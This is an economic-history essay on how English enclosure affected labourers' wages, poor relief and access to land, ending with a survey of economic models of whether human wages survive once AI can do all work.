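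The historian Norma Landau objected that the examinations did not measure unemployment. She argued that in the eighteenth century, parishes often examined newcomers who had no need of relief, to keep track of who had moved in. The examination dates would then reflect when people moved or when magistrates were available. Snell replied that the monthly patterns matched what was known about farming in each region, and that he had checked them against orders to remove people to their home parishes. He also pointed out that a clerk might charge three to seven shillings for an examination, as much as a labourer earned in a week, which gave parishes a reason to avoid unnecessary ones.

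Snell's reply makes it likely that the examinations contain real information about seasonal work, but it gives less support for using them to measure change over time. From 1795, a parish could generally no longer remove people just because they might need relief in future. In 1801, the courts ruled that an old examination was not valid evidence if the person had since died, run away or become insane, so there was less point in examining healthy newcomers. People examined in 1810 were therefore more likely to be in real need than people examined in 1770. Some of the apparent change in unemployment between those dates may be due to a change in whom the magistrates questioned.

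Even if every examination concerned someone out of work, the method would show only how unemployment was spread over the year, not how much there was. If twice as many people lost their jobs in every month, the seasonal pattern would be the same.

### Women's pay

Women had done much of the work on the commons, so it mattered to their families whether wages could replace what that work had provided. Snell found that the pay of female farm servants in eastern England fell between 1770 and 1790, while men's pay rose. Joyce Burnette used farm accounts to estimate that women day labourers earned 60 percent as much as men in the 1740s and 46 percent a century later.

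Duan tested whether enclosure caused this widening gap. It might have done so for several reasons. Corn growing replaced some dairying, which had employed many women. Large corn farms needed extra workers mainly at harvest, when farmers tended to prefer men. Women who had lost the use of a common also had more reason to look for paid work, and their competition for jobs could have lowered wages.

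Duan's dissertation combines 351 records of women's pay with 83 existing comparisons of men's and women's pay. Duan averaged these into 109 observations, each for one county in one period, and compared them with the share of the county's enclosure that took place in that period. On average, women earned 73 percent as much as men in 1750–70 but only 36 percent as much in 1796–1824. Duan attributes about 2 percentage points of this fall, or 6 percent of it, to enclosure and concludes that other changes mattered much more.

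Even this small effect is doubtful. The 73 percent figure comes from only six observations, all from the north, and is well above Burnette's estimate for the 1740s. When Duan leaves out one observation from Bedfordshire, in which women earned 20 percent more than men, enclosure's share of the fall drops from 6 percent to 1.5 percent. Duan also measures each county's enclosure as a share of that county's own total by 1850, so a county such as Kent, with hardly any Acts, goes from zero to 100 percent just as Northamptonshire does. This is a poor way to test whether counties with more enclosure had a wider pay gap.

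Other changes could easily have been more important. Spinning machines took away one of the main ways women earned money at home, which would have sent many of them looking for farm work. The scythe slowly replaced the sickle for cutting corn in some districts, and farmers usually gave the heavier tool to men.

Women could have lost a lot from enclosure even if it had little effect on the pay gap, because pay records include only women whom farmers hired. If a farmer dismissed a dairymaid and she found no other job, her lost income would not appear in the average.

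### Engels' pause

National wage series cover many more people than any of these studies, but historians disagree about how much real wages (money wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose. In 1983, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. But in 1998, Charles Feinstein found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the harm to health from living in towns.

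Much of the disagreement is about prices. Money wages and bread prices both rose during the wars with France and fell afterwards, and historians have to decide how much weight to give to bread, rent and clothing. Gregory Clark later built a real-wage series for building workers that rose faster than Feinstein's. Allen examined the price data behind both and reached a result much closer to Feinstein's.

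In 2009, Allen compared Feinstein's wages with estimates of national output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described the poverty of English workers. If both figures used the same prices, the share of output that went to workers must have fallen by almost a quarter (1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.77). After about 1840, wages began to keep up with output.

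The pause resembles the outcome that Weitzman's theory predicts for enclosure, where total output rises while workers become worse off or gain very little. It also overlaps with the second burst of Acts. But Allen explained it by new technology and slow capital accumulation, not enclosure. He argued that the technology raised the demand for capital and so increased profits, and that wages began to rise with output only after the owners of capital had saved and invested enough of those profits.

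Allen also found that the share of income going to profits grew at the expense of both labour and land. If enclosure had been the main cause of the pause in wage growth, the landowners' share should have risen. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who left the land could have raised town employers' profits by competing for jobs there. Still, enclosure was at most one of several causes, alongside rapid population growth, war and new machinery.

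Wages also rose much more in the north than in the south. In the data Duan uses, men's average daily pay on farms in 1750–70 was 18.3 pence south of a line from the Severn to the Wash and 16.3 pence north of it. By 1838–45 it was 20.3 pence in the south and 22.6 pence in the north. Before adjustment for prices, pay rose by 11 percent in the south and 39 percent in the north.

Northern farmers had to compete with mines and factories for workers, while labourers in Dorset or Suffolk had few other employers. Both regions had some enclosure, so industry probably explains more of this difference than enclosure does. This suggests that losing the commons was less harmful to labourers who had another employer within walking distance.

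### What a wage series leaves out

No national wage series can isolate the effect of enclosure, because so much else changed at the same time. Population growth tended to lower wages and industry to raise them, and we don't know what wages would have been without enclosure. Migration can also change the average. If a labourer leaves a village for a better-paid job in Leeds, the national average rises even if nobody who stayed behind earns more.

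Wage series also leave out what people got from the commons. Suppose a labourer earned £18 a year and his wife kept a cow, which Tan estimates was worth £2.48 a year after costs. The family loses the cow after enclosure, but there is more farm work and his earnings rise by 10 percent to £19.80. A wage series would show a gain of 10 percent, although the family's income has fallen by 3 percent, from £20.48. A neighbour with the same earnings but no cow would be 10 percent better off. If Shaw-Taylor's count is right, most labourers had no cow to lose, though some may have lost fuel from the commons.

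Many wage series also use daily or weekly rates, which do not show how much work people had. A labourer paid seven shillings a week earned £18 4s. if he worked all year, but £15 8s., or 15 percent less, if he was out of work for eight weeks in winter.

The opposite problem arises if people were working more days. One estimate that Duan reports has men working 231 days in 1750 and 343 in 1800, which could have raised a man's yearly earnings by almost half without any increase in his daily wage. Another has about 280 days in 1771 and close to 300 in 1800. Some of this would be a real gain for men who had wanted more work. But if a man took on extra days because his family had lost its cow and its free fuel, his higher earnings would partly reflect that loss.

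Physical evidence avoids some of these problems, since milk affects children's growth whether or not their family bought it. Sara Horrell and Deborah Oxley studied regional differences in diet and height during the Industrial Revolution. According to Duan, they found that enclosing common land worsened the diet of farming households and made people shorter. Height also depends on disease and on how hard children worked, so it can't be converted into a sum of money, but this result suggests that extra wages did not fully replace the lost food.

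### Better off than whom?

Historians who ask whether enclosure made labourers poorer may be making any of three comparisons. The most direct is between the same people before and after their common was enclosed. Evidence on grazing and land sales suggests that many of the smallholders and cottagers who lost a cow were worse off. For labourers with no common rights, the effect depends on whether they got more work and what it paid. Very few records follow one household's whole income through an enclosure, so historians mostly have to rely on averages.

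Researchers can also compare enclosed villages with unenclosed ones in the same years, as was done both by Crafts and by Heldring and colleagues. This removes the effects of wars, harvests and prices that were common to both. But labourers could walk to the next parish for work. If enclosure put thirty people in one village out of a job, they would have pushed down wages in its unenclosed neighbour too, and the comparison would understate the harm. If enclosure created jobs, the benefit could also have spread to the neighbour, and the comparison would understate that too.

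The people who gained from rising wages were mostly not the people who had lost the commons. Long wage series compare grandchildren with their grandparents. The grandchildren were usually better off, and certainly were by 1900, since real wages more than doubled between 1840 and the end of the century. Enclosure may even have contributed to this rise, if it helped farmers to feed the growing towns. But a labourer who was forty when his parish was enclosed in 1795 would have been eighty-five in 1840, when wages were only beginning to grow as fast as output.

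## What could the poor fall back on once the commons were gone?

A labourer who lost the use of a common sometimes had other support besides his wages. His parish had a duty to support him if he could not support himself, and in some villages he could rent pasture for a cow or a small plot for potatoes. Such help could be worth as much as the grazing he had lost, but he needed somebody else's agreement to get it, often his employer's or his landlord's.

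### Poor relief before 1834

Acts of 1598 and 1601 made each parish responsible for its own poor. Parish overseers collected a tax, the poor rate, from the occupiers of land and houses. They used it to put able-bodied people to work, apprentice poor children and support those too old or ill to work. The economic historian George Boyer notes that most recipients in the seventeenth century were elderly people, orphans or widows with young children.

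Poor relief grew quickly after 1750. Real spending per head more than doubled by 1803, and total spending rose from 1 percent of national income to 2.7 percent in 1818–20. In the rural south and east, men made up about a third of recipients in 1760 and nearly two-thirds in 1820. But in two Bedfordshire communities that the historian Samantha Williams studied, payments nearly always went to the elderly and single mothers, according to the University of Cambridge.

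The best-known form of relief is the bread scale that Berkshire magistrates adopted at Speenhamland on 6 May 1795. When a gallon loaf cost a shilling, a man was to have at least 3s. a week for himself and 1s. 6d. each for his wife and children. When the loaf cost 1s. 4d., the figures rose to 4s. and 1s. 10d. The minimum for a couple with two children went up from 7s. 6d. to 9s. 6d., and the parish made up any shortfall in the family's earnings. This was better protection against a bad harvest than most wages gave, but parishes typically used such scales only while food was expensive.

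Allowances for large families lasted longer. Boyer (1989), in *Malthus Was Right After All*, reports that more than 90 percent of south-eastern parishes paid them in 1824. The usual rate was 1s. 6d. a week for each child from the third, fourth or fifth onwards, so one child's allowance came to £3.90 a year, or about 14 percent of a labourer's earnings in 1832. Tan estimates that a cow on the common was also worth 14 percent of a labourer's wage, though an earlier and lower one. The cow fed a family of any size, but the allowance stopped once the older children reached ten or twelve.

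Parish relief and a cow also differed in how they affected a man's dealings with his employer. *Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page 2008) describes Todenham in Gloucestershire, where the parish reckoned that a couple with four children needed 10s. a week and made up any shortfall in the father's wage. It added 2s. if he earned 8s., 3s. if his employer cut his wage to 7s., and 1s. if he found work at 9s. The family's income was the same in each case, so he had little reason to hold out for higher pay. A family with a cow had the milk whatever he earned, so a higher wage still left it better off.

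### Who could claim, and where

Clark and Page describe relief as a right, because anyone the parish refused could appeal to a magistrate. In 1795, for example, the overseer at Ardleigh in Essex gave John Lilly five shillings "on complaint by order". Daunton, in *Let them shift for themselves*, a review of Steve Hindle's book on relief before 1750, calls relief discretionary rather than an entitlement. An applicant might have to enter a workhouse or let the parish apprentice his children to get help. In practice, the poor had a strong claim to some kind of support but little say over its amount or form.

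The poor could also claim relief only in the parish where they had a legal settlement. From 1662 a parish could send away a newcomer within forty days of arrival if he seemed likely to need it. Adam Smith thought this seriously hindered people from moving to find work. Boyer finds that parishes used the power selectively, against single women, older workers and men with large families. Even after Parliament limited removals in 1795, a Berkshire labourer who lost a new job in Lancashire might have to go home to get help.

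### Did relief replace what families had lost?

Boyer (2009), in *The Development and Administration of the Old Poor Law in Rural Areas*, attributes the growth of poor relief partly to the loss of land on which labourers had grown food and grazed animals. Spinning and other work at home also declined, and men were more often out of work in winter. Boyer concludes that relief served mainly as unemployment pay for the slack season. Real spending on relief had begun to rise quickly at least twenty years before the Speenhamland meeting, so the bread scale adopted there did not start the increase.

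Boyer's evidence is stronger for lost earnings than for lost commons. In *The Old Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market in Southern England*, Boyer (1986) compared parishes and linked relief spending to their crops, the political power of farmers who hired labour, distance from London and work in cottage industry. The summary of results does not mention access to land. In his later survey, Boyer accepts Shaw-Taylor's finding that few labourers had common rights, and thinks earlier historians probably overstated the harm enclosure did them.

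County figures suggest the same. The relief figures below are from Boyer and the enclosure figures are from Slater, who counted only Acts that enclosed at least some open ploughland. His count includes Acts passed after 1803.

| County | Land enclosed by these Acts | People on relief, 1802–3 | Relief spending per head, 1802–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sussex | 1.9% | 22.6% | 22s. 7d. |
| Berkshire | 26.0% | 20.0% | 15s. 1d. |
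| Oxfordshire | 45.6% | 19.4% | 16s. 2d. |
| Essex | 2.2% | 16.4% | 12s. 1d. |
| Warwickshire | 25.0% | 13.3% | 11s. 3d. |
| Nottinghamshire | 32.5% | 6.8% | 6s. 4d. |
| Lancashire | 0% | 6.7% | 4s. 5d. |

Sussex had the highest relief spending of these counties but hardly any parliamentary enclosure, while Nottinghamshire had a great deal of enclosure and low spending. Recent parliamentary enclosure therefore wasn't the main reason some counties spent so much more than others. Sussex labourers might have lost their commons earlier, though, so landlessness and relief could still be linked.

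Poor relief also benefited the farmers who hired labour. The parish vestry, a meeting of ratepayers, controlled spending, and Boyer, in *Politics and Welfare*, explains that large occupiers could have up to six votes each. Suppose a labourer will stay in the village only if his family gets £28 a year. A farmer who needs him for ten months can pay him all £28, or pay him £24 and leave the parish to provide the other £4 over the winter. If the farmers who hire labour pay 60 percent of the poor rate, then shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farmers pay the other 40 percent, or £1.60 of the £4. The family gets £28 either way, so that £1.60 is a subsidy to the employers.

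Clark and Page's figures don't fit this explanation very well. They found that region explained most of the variation they could account for among 787 parishes, and that parishes in counties with more ploughland did not spend more. They used county averages for ploughland, so they could easily have missed differences between neighbouring parishes. The historian Steven King thinks attitudes to welfare simply differed between regions.

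Self-interest is easier to see in the Lancashire cotton town of Bolton. In *‘Individual, Illegal, and Unjust Purposes’*, Dryburgh (2003) studied about 2,000 applications for relief made there between 1820 and 1825. Nearly half were for help with rent. The relief committee granted 44 percent of these, compared with 37.5 percent of requests for a weekly cash payment. Many committee members owned houses, and Dryburgh argues that they favoured paying rent because the money went to landlords like themselves.

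### The workhouse

By the 1820s relief had powerful critics. Thomas Malthus argued that it encouraged labourers to marry early and have children they could not support. In 1830 and 1831 farm labourers across the south broke threshing machines and burned ricks in the Swing riots, and the government then appointed a commission on the Poor Laws. Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick wrote its report, published in 1834. They accepted that nobody should starve, but proposed "less eligibility", the principle that a pauper should always live worse than the lowest-paid independent labourer.

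The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions, most of which built workhouses. An able-bodied man who asked for help was now supposed to get it only if he moved into one with his family. Life there was deliberately monotonous and confined. The aim was to discourage people from applying, since keeping someone in a workhouse cost more than helping them at home, by 63 percent in 1842 according to the 2019 version of *Welfare reform, 1834*.

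Many unions evaded the rules, for instance by recording unemployed men as sick, but Boyer's figures show that spending per head, adjusted for prices, still fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841. Clark and Page find that relief dropped from an average of £1.07 a head to £0.68 in parishes that had been spending more than £0.60, and hardly changed elsewhere.

The commissioners had promised that labourers would gain, because they would work harder and farmers would pay them more. Boyer (2009), in *The New Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market, 1834–1850*, concludes that ending relief at home did not raise labourers' living standards. Clark and Page used land rents to test whether relief had made farming less efficient. If it had, each £1 cut from relief should have raised rents by more than the £1 saved in tax. They found no evidence of this extra rise. On this evidence, the reform mostly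 moved money from the poor to property owners.

Poor relief was a weak fallback because other people controlled it. When an enclosure Act ended a common right, its owner received land, but a labourer who lost his relief allowance received nothing in return. Hardly any labourers could vote for the Parliament that changed the rules. They kept a legal claim to relief, so the 1834 Poor Law did not leave them to starve. But under its principle of less eligibility, relief had to be worse than the worst-paid job, so it could not help anyone turn that job down.

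### Land for a cow

Arthur Young had promoted enclosure for decades when he set out in 1800 to learn what it had done to the poor. He had full details for 37 enclosed parishes, and the labourers had escaped harm in only twelve of them, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history. These parishes may not have been typical, but Young had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage.

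Young still supported enclosure. Evidence from twelve parishes convinced him that it could go ahead without hurting the poor, provided that Acts contained clauses to protect them. In *An inquiry into the propriety of applying wastes* (1801), he proposed using waste to give poor families enough land for a cow. He argued that families with property stayed off relief even when food was scarce, so the plan would also save ratepayers money. He wrote that the poor could truthfully say they had owned a cow and an Act of Parliament had taken it. Parliament did not adopt the plan.

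Some landlords were already doing something similar on their own estates. In a letter of January 1796, which Slater reprints, the Earl of Winchilsea reported that 70 to 80 labourers on his land in Rutland kept one to four cows each. He thought a good manager cleared about £4 6s. 8d. a year from each cow, well above Tan's average. If a cow died, the family could usually beg or borrow the money for another.

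Winchilsea ranked the situations a labourer might be in. The best was to have enclosed grass for summer and winter, with a garden near the house. A common right plus a meadow for hay would have been nearly as good if others had not overstocked most commons. On this view, a rented cow pasture could fully replace a common. He wanted labourers to pay the same rent as a farmer would, so that the landlord would lose nothing.

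Few landlords followed Winchilsea's example, and he blamed the farmers. He wrote that they wanted the land for themselves and "rather wish to have the labourers more dependent upon them". Land agents sided with the farmers because it was less trouble to collect rent from six tenants than from sixty. In the Midlands, farmers had taken over many cottagers' cow pastures in this way, without any Act of Parliament.

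The arrangement could last a century where a landlord kept it up. Slater cites a 1901 account of four Rutland parishes that still had 43 small occupiers with grass holdings, though there had once been many more. One pasture of 102 acres provided grazing for 80 cows. The tenants were fairly secure as long as the estate's owners believed in the system, but had no common right to defend if a later owner did not.

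### Allotments

An allotment was a much smaller substitute, typically about a quarter of an acre that a labourer rented to grow potatoes and other vegetables. It might also feed a pig but was far too small for a cow. Tankard notes in *‘A garden to every cottage’* that the movement to provide allotments gained momentum after the Swing riots. Landlords hoped that men with something to lose would be less likely to burn ricks, and that families who grew some of their own food would need less poor relief. Many also set rules, such as a ban on digging on Sundays, and could evict a tenant who committed a crime.

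The economist Boaz Moselle argued in 1995 that allotments added significantly to labourers' incomes. Jeremy Burchardt, who wrote the first systematic history of the early allotment movement, thought they did more than anything else to offset the pressures on the rural poor in the first half of the nineteenth century. A man could dig a quarter of an acre in the evenings with his family's help, without giving up paid work. Allotments let families use their spare time to grow food, much as commons had let them use it to cut furze for fuel.

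Many farmers disliked allotments. Archer (2003), in *The Nineteenth‐Century Allotment*, criticises Moselle for treating allotments too much as a matter of economics. Archer finds that landlords and clergymen provided most of the plots in East Anglia, and that farmers resented it. Their hostility makes sense if allotments meant that a labourer no longer depended entirely on his employer for food, though he now had to stay on good terms with the squire or the vicar.

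Allotments reached only some of the people who might have wanted them. Official returns counted roughly 240,000 in 1873, about one for every three adult male farm labourers in the 1831 census, and not all the tenants were labourers. Allotments were also unevenly spread. In Sussex, where poor relief had been high, Tankard finds that they were never widespread and that some cottages had no garden either.

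Enclosure itself provided very few allotments. The Act of 1845 allowed the Enclosure Commissioners to reserve land for allotments and recreation when they enclosed waste. By 1869 the Commissioners had dealt with about 615,000 acres and set aside some 2,200 for allotments, less than half a percent. Even at a quarter of an acre each, that was enough for fewer than 9,000 families in the whole country.

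### Saving the last commons

By then the strongest opposition to enclosure came from the towns. Londoners wanted to walk and play on land that builders wanted for houses. In 1865 the Liberal politician George Shaw-Lefevre and others founded the Commons Preservation Society, which fought enclosures in court by finding people who still held common rights. The next year Augustus Smith, a landowner with rights over Berkhamsted Common in Hertfordshire, paid a gang of labourers to come from London by night train and pull down Lord Brownlow's iron fences. An Act of 1866 largely stopped the enclosure of commons around the capital.

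The Commons Act of 1876 extended protection to the rest of the country. The commissioners could no longer recommend an enclosure unless it would benefit the neighbourhood as well as the owners, and the Act encouraged them to regulate commons as open spaces instead. Enclosure had soon nearly stopped. The protection came too late to save any grazing for most labourers, and it did little for people who wanted to live off the land.

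At Loughton in Essex, villagers had long cut branches in Epping Forest for winter fuel. A labourer named Thomas Willingale became famous for defending the custom when the lord of the manor fenced off the trees. The campaign to save the forest succeeded, and an Act of 1878 opened it permanently to the public for recreation but ended the cutting of branches. The villagers received compensation, some of which paid for a public hall.

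## When does trade with AI leave people no worse off than living without it?

English labourers who had lost the use of a common had to live mainly on wages. Economists now disagree about whether people could still live on wages if AI became better than them at every job. Much of the optimism rests on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries.

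### Comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in a product if they give up less of other things to make it than their trading partner does. Roberts points out in *Treasure Island* that someone who wants fish can catch it or collect water to trade for it. The better choice is whichever requires giving up less.

In this invented example, a person with one plot of land trades with an AI firm.

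| | Food in a day | Or cloth in a day | Cost of making one cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with one plot | 10 | 5 | 2 food |
| AI firm | 1,000 | 2,000 | Half a food |

The firm is 100 times as productive as the person at growing food and 400 times as productive at making cloth. But the person gives up 2 units of food to make each unit of cloth, while the firm gives up only half a unit, so the person should grow food and buy cloth.

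Living alone, the person might spend 60 percent of the day on food and the rest on cloth, and end up with 6 food and 2 cloth. If the firm trades cloth for food one for one, the person can grow 10 food, sell 4 of them and have 6 food and 4 cloth. The firm gains too, because it gives up 4 cloth for food that it would have had to give up 8 cloth to grow.

Any price between half a unit and 2 units of food per unit of cloth leaves both sides better off. A firm with no competitors could charge almost 2 units of food, and the person would gain very little. If many such firms competed, they would bid the price down to half a unit, and the person would have 6 units of food and 8 of cloth. Trading with someone far more productive is therefore not a disadvantage in itself, and can be very profitable.

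### The autarky guarantee

Autarky means living from one's own production, without trade. The autarky guarantee is the result that voluntary trade leaves a person no worse off than autarky, as long as autarky stays available. This holds because the person can always turn down the firm's cloth and go back to 6 food and 2 cloth, so they will accept only an offer that is at least as good.

This assumes that the person can refuse a bad offer and still has the land, energy and tools to produce 6 food and 2 cloth. Land alone may not be enough. Suppose the plot grows 11 food a day, and the person trades 1 of that for energy to pump water. If AI firms need so much energy that its price rises eightfold, the person must trade 8 food for the same energy and has 3 left. Strictly speaking, the guarantee never covered this person, because someone who buys energy is already trading.

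The blog post *Wages under superintelligence* makes a similar argument about tools. If AI can produce more with each machine than people can, AI firms will outbid people for machines, and human workers will earn only what they can make with their bare hands. A commenter objected that groups such as the Amish already live largely apart from the modern economy, and that others could do the same. But Amish farmers need land, so their example is less encouraging for people who don't already have any and would have to compete with AI firms to rent or buy it.

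The guarantee also compares trade with living alone, so people can still end up worse off than they were before AI. A comment on *Comparative advantage and when to blow up your island* notes that once there are more than two traders, a newcomer can make some of them worse off. Suppose a weaver can make 5 cloth or grow 5 food in a day, and earns 7.5 food a day by selling cloth to neighbours for 1.5 food each. If an AI firm starts selling cloth for 1 food, the weaver has to match that price and earns 5 food a day, a third less. The guarantee still holds, because the weaver could never have grown more than 5 food a day alone.

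### An offer for the plot

Now suppose the AI firm wants the plot for its machines and offers 80 units of food a day to use it, eight times as much as the person could grow there.

An owner can accept and be much better off. If food trades one for one with cloth, an owner with 80 food a day could trade 74 for cloth and keep 6 to eat. An owner who dislikes the offer can refuse it and go on farming.

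A tenant has no such choice. The firm offers 80 food in rent and the tenant harvests only 10, so the landlord will let the land to the firm when the lease ends. Someone who has used the plot only by custom is in the same position, but has no lease to delay the change. In both cases the landowner receives the 80 food, and the person who worked the plot has only labour to sell.

A former tenant's labour may not be worth much. Suppose a person needs 5 units of food a day to live, and a machine can do a day's human work for 1 unit's worth of energy and upkeep. No employer will pay the tenant more than 1 unit for that work. The tenant still has a comparative advantage in something, and 1 unit is better than nothing, but the tenant needs 5 to live.

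Every trade here is voluntary, and total output has risen, as it did in Weitzman's model of enclosure. The tenant is still no worse off than with no trade, but living without trade now means having nothing, whereas before the offer it meant having 6 food and 2 cloth (less any rent). The landlord could give the tenant 10 food a day, the plot's whole former harvest, and still keep 70, but nothing in the market makes the landlord do so.

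### Could people keep well-paid work?

The economics writer Noah Smith has made the best-known case that people might still have good jobs even if AI can one day do every task better than they do. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argued that this is possible because compute, or computing power, will always be limited, and its owners will want to put it to its best use.

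In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would therefore produce $1,000 less, so the human should see the patient. Smith added that a society made rich by AI might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

The human doctor's pay depends on compute staying expensive. If an hour of the doctor's time does a fifth as much as the compute, nobody will pay the doctor more than a fifth of what the compute costs. Suppose compute becomes so abundant that there is no valuable engineering work left for it, and its price falls from $2,000 to $50. The doctor could then charge at most $10. Smith answers that the price would not fall like this, because a richer society would keep finding valuable new uses for AI. He may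 be right, but that is a prediction about demand and doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith complained that many readers thought he was promising good jobs, when he had said only that they were possible. His argument requires AI to be limited by something people can work without, such as compute, rather than by energy or land, which people also need. If owners of AI can turn more energy into more compute, they may bid up the price of energy until other people cannot afford fuel or even food.

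Smith compares this to what happened to horses. They could still pull things after the motor vehicle arrived, but the city land for their stables and the human time spent on them had become more valuable in other uses. He also mentions the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved, and he favours some legal limit on how much land and energy data centres can use. He also notes that the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years, while energy prices have hardly changed. If problems specific to chip-making keep compute scarce, human pay might hold up without such a limit.

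In *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, the blogger Charles Dillon accepts that comparative advantage would still apply with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. But comparative advantage only shows who should do which task to produce the most. It doesn't determine what anyone earns, and the market wage could be too low to live on. Dillon points out that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, although they too have a comparative advantage in something. This proves that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a minimum income, but not that trading with richer countries made those people poor, so it is weaker evidence about what trade with AI would do.

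Dillon and Smith disagree less than it first seems, since Smith never said that comparative advantage guaranteed a living wage. They differ mainly over how cheap AI labour will become. Dillon thinks that if AI labour is cheap enough and easy enough to expand, wages for human work should approach zero. People would then need some other income, such as state benefits or a share of AI profits.

### Restrepo's no-AGI zone

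The most direct attempt to prove that trade with AI leaves people no worse off than living without it is *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo. The paper assumes that AI can do all work given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. It also assumes competitive markets, in which everyone earns what they add to output.

In this model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Some other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may remain entirely human. A worker's wage settles at or below the cost of the compute that could do the same job. The wage stays above zero because that compute has other valuable uses.

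Labour's share of total income approaches zero as compute grows. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute. If computers supply another 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If computers supply 9,900 units, workers receive 1 percent, although their wages are the same. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, while all the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴.

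Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as in a world without AI. In the proof, a small, representative group of workers moves to a "no-AGI zone", where they work as people did before AI. They would produce as much there as they used to earn. The rest of the economy would lose what they now add, which equals their current wages. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move cannot raise total output. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

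The proof covers total wages, so it allows some workers to lose. If two people who each earned 10 now earn 19 and 2, the total has gone up. The proof also requires that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Restrepo says the argument fails if production needs other finite inputs, because people in the no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. In the plot example, the tenant cannot move to such a zone because the AI firm has already rented the land.

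Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, partly because AI should also help expand the supply of land and energy. In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They think scarce materials, space and energy could still hold back growth. They also note that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation. His result therefore doesn't show that workers would gain compared with today, when machines already do part of the work.

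### When land is fixed

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, adds land to a standard model of the economy:

- Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (both human and AI), K is machinery and buildings, and W is land. Investment can increase everything except land, and AI workers can fully replace human ones.

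If land accounts for a tenth of output (c = 0.1) and labour and machinery both grow 1,000-fold, total output rises about 500-fold, and so does the rent of an acre. The wage falls by half, because each worker has a thousandth as much land.

Better technology could reverse this. In the same example, doubling A would restore the original wage. Barnett thinks AI could speed up innovation enough to keep wages rising for many years. But he does not think innovation can go on forever, since growth of even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding AI workers pushes wages down.

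In a poor farming society, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. If AI workers cost less to run than a person costs to feed, this floor disappears. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, state benefits or charity.

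An earlier paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), reaches a similar result even if AI never learns to do everything. In its basic model, wages could rise forever if enough tasks always remained for people. When the model also included a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that received a tenth of income, wages peaked after about ten years and later fell to the return on capital. The fixed resource held back investment, so capital could not grow fast enough to keep labour scarce. In another version, without the fixed resource, AI sped up research and wages rose along with everything else. The paper did not model the fixed resource and faster research together.

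AI need not make land more expensive, however. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who divide their money between automated goods, land and everything else. Suppose they spend 40 out of every 100 on automated goods. If AI halves the price of these goods and people buy 50% more of them, they spend only 30. Some of the 10 they save goes towards land, and its price rises by about a sixth. If they instead buy more than twice as many goods, they have less left for land and its price falls. But the model assumes that only people use land, so it leaves out how AI firms would push up the price if they wanted land for their machines.

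### Other limits on AI

Some models leave out land and look for other reasons human work might keep its value. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers whether the world will run out of compute or well-defined tasks to use it on. Suppose AI can solve 80 percent of problems, each worth 1. If it costs 0.3 to turn a messy real need into a task that AI can attempt, firms keep creating tasks until compute becomes scarce and earns 0.5. People then earn wages because their work saves compute. If creating a task costs 0.9, firms stop creating tasks and compute becomes plentiful enough to be free. Everyone less capable than the AI is then out of work, and the income goes to whoever owns the existing tasks.

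Trade with AI can leave people worse off only if AI can work alone. If the law or the nature of the work requires a person for each task, all the income goes to labour, however good the AI is. Garicano's example is radiology, where AI beat doctors on some tests years ago but radiologists' pay has reached record levels.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model by assuming that AI can never do one essential kind of physical work. In the version with the simplest production formula, labour keeps a fixed share of income, and wages grow with the economy. The prediction that labour's share will vanish therefore depends on AI also being able to do all essential physical work, with the help of robots.

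In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) study who pays for automation. Workers' savings help to fund investment, so automation that cuts workers' incomes could also reduce the funding for further automation. They define "breakaway" as the point at which the savings of those who own capital and AI can pay for further automation on their own. After that, falling wages would no longer slow automation down. They also show that average pay can be misleading. If 100 jobs paying 10 each become 20 jobs paying 15 each, average pay rises by half while total pay falls from 1,000 to 300.

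| Model | Land and other fixed resources | Compute or AI labour | Who owns what | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, with a fixed resource | Fixed supply | Grows through saving, like other capital | One typical household owns everything | Rise, then fall to the return on capital |
| Barnett | Fixed supply | AI workers multiply | Not specified | May rise for years, then probably fall below subsistence |
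| Restrepo | None that limit output | Grows without limit | Compute has owners, who receive most income | Capped by the cost of compute, but no lower in total than without AI |
| Garicano | No land, but tasks can run out | Scarce or plentiful | Tasks and compute can both earn income for their owners | Nothing for the less skilled if AI works alone and tasks run out |
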